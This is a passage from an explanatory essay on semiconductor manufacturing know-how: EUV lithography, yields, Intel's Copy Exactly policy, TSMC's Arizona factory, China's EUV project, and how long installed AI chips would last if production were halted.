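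5. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, building the transistors first and then the wiring that connects them.
6. Workers test the chips, cut up the wafer and package each AI chip next to stacks of fast memory.

The finest layers of a chip are printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In an EUV machine, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off the light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives these details and a price of around $250 million per machine. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines, and it gets the mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Most of the photoresist for EUV comes from a few Japanese firms. Three companies make nearly all of the stacked memory, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading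 AI chips.

The design files are explicit knowledge, and a company can preserve them as easily as it preserves model weights. But several other steps in making chips depend on one firm or a few.

### Why the recipe is not enough

A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and one defect ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the chip in square centimetres, and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, covers about eight square centimetres, while a phone processor covers about one.

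| Defects per square centimetre | Phone chip (1 cm²) | AI chip (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

Actual yields of AI chips are higher than this, because makers switch off a chip's faulty sections and sell it anyway. Even so, a poorly tuned factory that could make phone chips profitably might produce hardly any usable large AI chips.

Engineers reduce defects by learning on the job. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* describes a new process as "ill understood" at first. Engineers improve it with deliberate experiments, which tie up machines that could be making chips to sell. According to Terwiesch and Xu (2004) in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, part of the work is removing the many differences between the written recipe and what happens when the factory runs at high volume. Some of what engineers learn applies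 only to the site where they learned it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that a company effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another site.

An impurity in an input can affect a product without the manufacturer knowing, as happened with Fogbank. In early 2019 TSMC scrapped a large number of wafers because a supplier's photoresist contained a polymer that should not have been there. TSMC said this would cut the quarter's revenue by about $550 million. This impurity did harm, unlike the one Fogbank needed, but in both cases the makers had not been testing for it. TSMC found the cause within weeks because it was in full production and could compare the bad batch with good ones, which a factory restarting after decades would not have.

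### Copying the paint

Intel's answer to this problem is a policy called Copy Exactly. Craig Barrett, who introduced it and later ran the company, explains its origin in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009). In the 1980s Intel had about six big factories that nominally used the same technology, but each manager chose the equipment and recipes, so moving a product between factories was nearly impossible. Barrett told 21 senior manufacturing managers that every factory would now be the same and that they could not outvote him. Intel's factories came to use the same equipment and recipe, and even the same paint, floor tiles and air conditioning.

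Barrett did not say that paint affects chips, and probably did not think so. The policy makes sense if engineers can't be sure which conditions matter, because copying them all is easier than finding out. The policy also stops local staff from making adjustments, and Barrett said this drove many of them nuts. So Copy Exactly is good evidence that Intel did not trust its written recipes to be complete, but it doesn't show that any particular unexplained condition mattered.

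Fong followed one small change through Intel's review system, a proposal to let a second batch of wafers wait inside a furnace and start automatically before anyone had measured the first. One earlier generation of Intel's process had allowed this, but the next had not. Fong gathered data on hundreds of batches from three factories, and the proposal still had to go through a formal review. Some of this caution had an obvious reason, since a furnace that drifted out of adjustment would ruin two batches instead of one.

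Copy Exactly only works while there is a good factory to copy. The Fogbank engineers no longer had one.

### Moving a process to Arizona

TSMC's factory in Phoenix shows how much effort it takes to transfer know-how when the original factories are still running. The company announced the project in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of people who could install the equipment, and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had already sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more. In August 2024 the *New York Times* reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

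Despite the postponement, the factory began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, within the original target year. That October, Bloomberg reported that the head of TSMC's American business had said the factory's early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable factories in Taiwan.

The construction delays are weak evidence about know-how. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, complained that every step needed a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. The yield is a better measure, and by that measure the transfer was complete. But TSMC needed about a thousand people who already knew the work, and it could check every result against a working factory. At first, the chips also had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, so Arizona had not taken over the whole process.

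### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and since 2018 the United States has pressed the Dutch government to block such sales. China has therefore tried to build its own.

According to Reuters, a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, about six years into a government drive for self-sufficiency in chips. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor because attempts to match the size of ASML's machines had failed. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

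The prototype depended on former ASML employees. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were recently retired engineers born in China, and at least some worked under false names. The government offered chip experts returning from abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, according to its policy documents. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and his team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These accounts come largely from anonymous sources, but they agree with what Collins found in the laser laboratories.

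The project has also tried to recover unwritten skill from equipment. It has salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought more through intermediaries. About a hundred recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera above each desk films the work, and those who succeed get a bonus. This approach has worked less well for the optics, and Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's poor performance largely on the lack of mirrors like those from Zeiss.

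By late 2026 the project had made only limited progress. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported in August that the prototype still had not produced chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Its output was 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine, as TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* pointed out about another Chinese source that used a different method.

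China is further along with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that mass production had begun. The numbers are apparently small, since James gives a figure of about five Chinese lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* attributes the comparison in its title to an analyst at the bank UBS, though it also describes Chinese machines for etching and depositing layers as world-class.

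Most forecasts put China at least a decade away from a viable EUV machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026) reports that the head of Zeiss also put the gap at about 15 years. Both companies want to keep selling to China, and a long lead makes their sales look less dangerous. However, the experts in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) also doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

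### How much it helps to know that a process works

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips followed 18 years later, in 2019. If the Chinese prototype makes chips in 2030, that step will have taken only five years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer quoted by Reuters, gives the obvious reason, that China isn't starting from zero. But 2030 is only a forecast, and a machine that has made its first working chip is still far from running reliably in a factory every day.

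Knowing that EUV lithography works did not make it easy for China to reproduce. China also had former ASML staff, second-hand parts, thousands of engineers and plenty of money, but after six years it had only got as far as a machine that produced light. Most of the countries that followed the United States in building a nuclear bomb had tested one within six years.

Other countries have shut China out of advanced chip technology, which is not quite the same as the whole world forgetting it. Export controls have slowed China's project, and they might not exist after a halt. But China can hire people who have recently done the work and buy parts from suppliers that are still in business. A restart could do neither if every advanced chip factory and its suppliers had been closed for thirty years. Ten to twenty years seems a reasonable guess for regaining what the world can make now. That would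 count as a genuine loss, because much of the time would go on new research.

### What a halt on AI chips would leave

A closure like that is very unlikely, because the same factories serve many other customers. TSMC said AI processors brought in close to 15% of its revenue in 2024, while smartphones brought in 35%. The AI share has grown since then, but phones, laptops, cars and servers would still need advanced chips if nobody could sell AI chips. A halt limited to AI chips would leave TSMC with spare capacity and ASML with fewer orders, but their engineers would still be using their skills.

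The industry is growing quickly. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to 凤凰网. Each new machine needs people who can install and maintain it, so the number of people with those skills is rising too. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry expert who attributes ASML's strong results mainly to demand from AI. A halt would therefore hurt ASML, but it was selling EUV machines for phone chips well before the AI boom.

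The skills most at risk are those needed for AI chips but not for phones. Stacked memory and the packaging that joins it to a large processor now go mostly into AI chips. If that market closed, the production lines would probably close too, and their staff would move to other work. But related work would continue, as it did with Rocketdyne's Delta engines. Memory makers would still make ordinary memory, so a restart might take a few years of relearning but would hardly require reinventing the technology.

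A ban would also have to define an AI chip. Nvidia made its RTX 4090 gaming graphics card on the same TSMC process as the H100. The card has much less memory and a slower connection to other chips, which makes it awkward for training large models, but someone with enough of these cards could still do useful work. Designers could get around a narrow definition by selling chips that fell just outside it, while a broad definition would cover ordinary computers.

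### How long the installed chips would last

Even if production stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years. Good data on how many fail are scarce. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faults in their memory, equivalent to faults in about 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so permanent failures were probably rarer. But the chips were nearly new, and older ones may fail more often. A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use.

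The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million H100s. The stock has grown a lot since, so this is a cautious figure. Suppose a frontier training run takes 10^27 calculations. An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, so the run would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days. The table applies three constant failure rates to a stock of 15 million.

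| Chips failing each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 30 years | Years until fewer than 290,000 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 77 |
| 9% | 39% | 15% | 6% | 42 |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% | 18 |

The 77-year figure is unrealistic because the failure rate would rise as the chips wore out. The surviving chips would also be scattered among many owners, and a large training run needs them in one place with fast connections. Still, the stock looks big enough to support training runs on the scale of 2026 for at least ten years, and probably for twenty. Owners could stretch it further by running the chips less, storing some and taking spare parts from broken machines. They could still buy new fans, power supplies and cables.

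Smaller projects could continue for much longer. The processors Mistral used for Large 4 were newer and faster than the H100, but a few tens of thousands of H100s could probably do the same job. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 40 of them would hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro with room to spare. Even in the bottom row of the table, about 19,000 chips remain after thirty years, enough for more than 400 copies of the model.

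New chips would not have to match the best of 2026 either. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, without EUV machines. Manufacturers can make somewhat more advanced chips with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, although Fouquet points out that this raises costs and lowers yields. An A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as an H100, so the same frontier run would need roughly 900,000 of them. That would be slow and very expensive, but Meta needed fewer than a thousand A100s to train OPT-175B.
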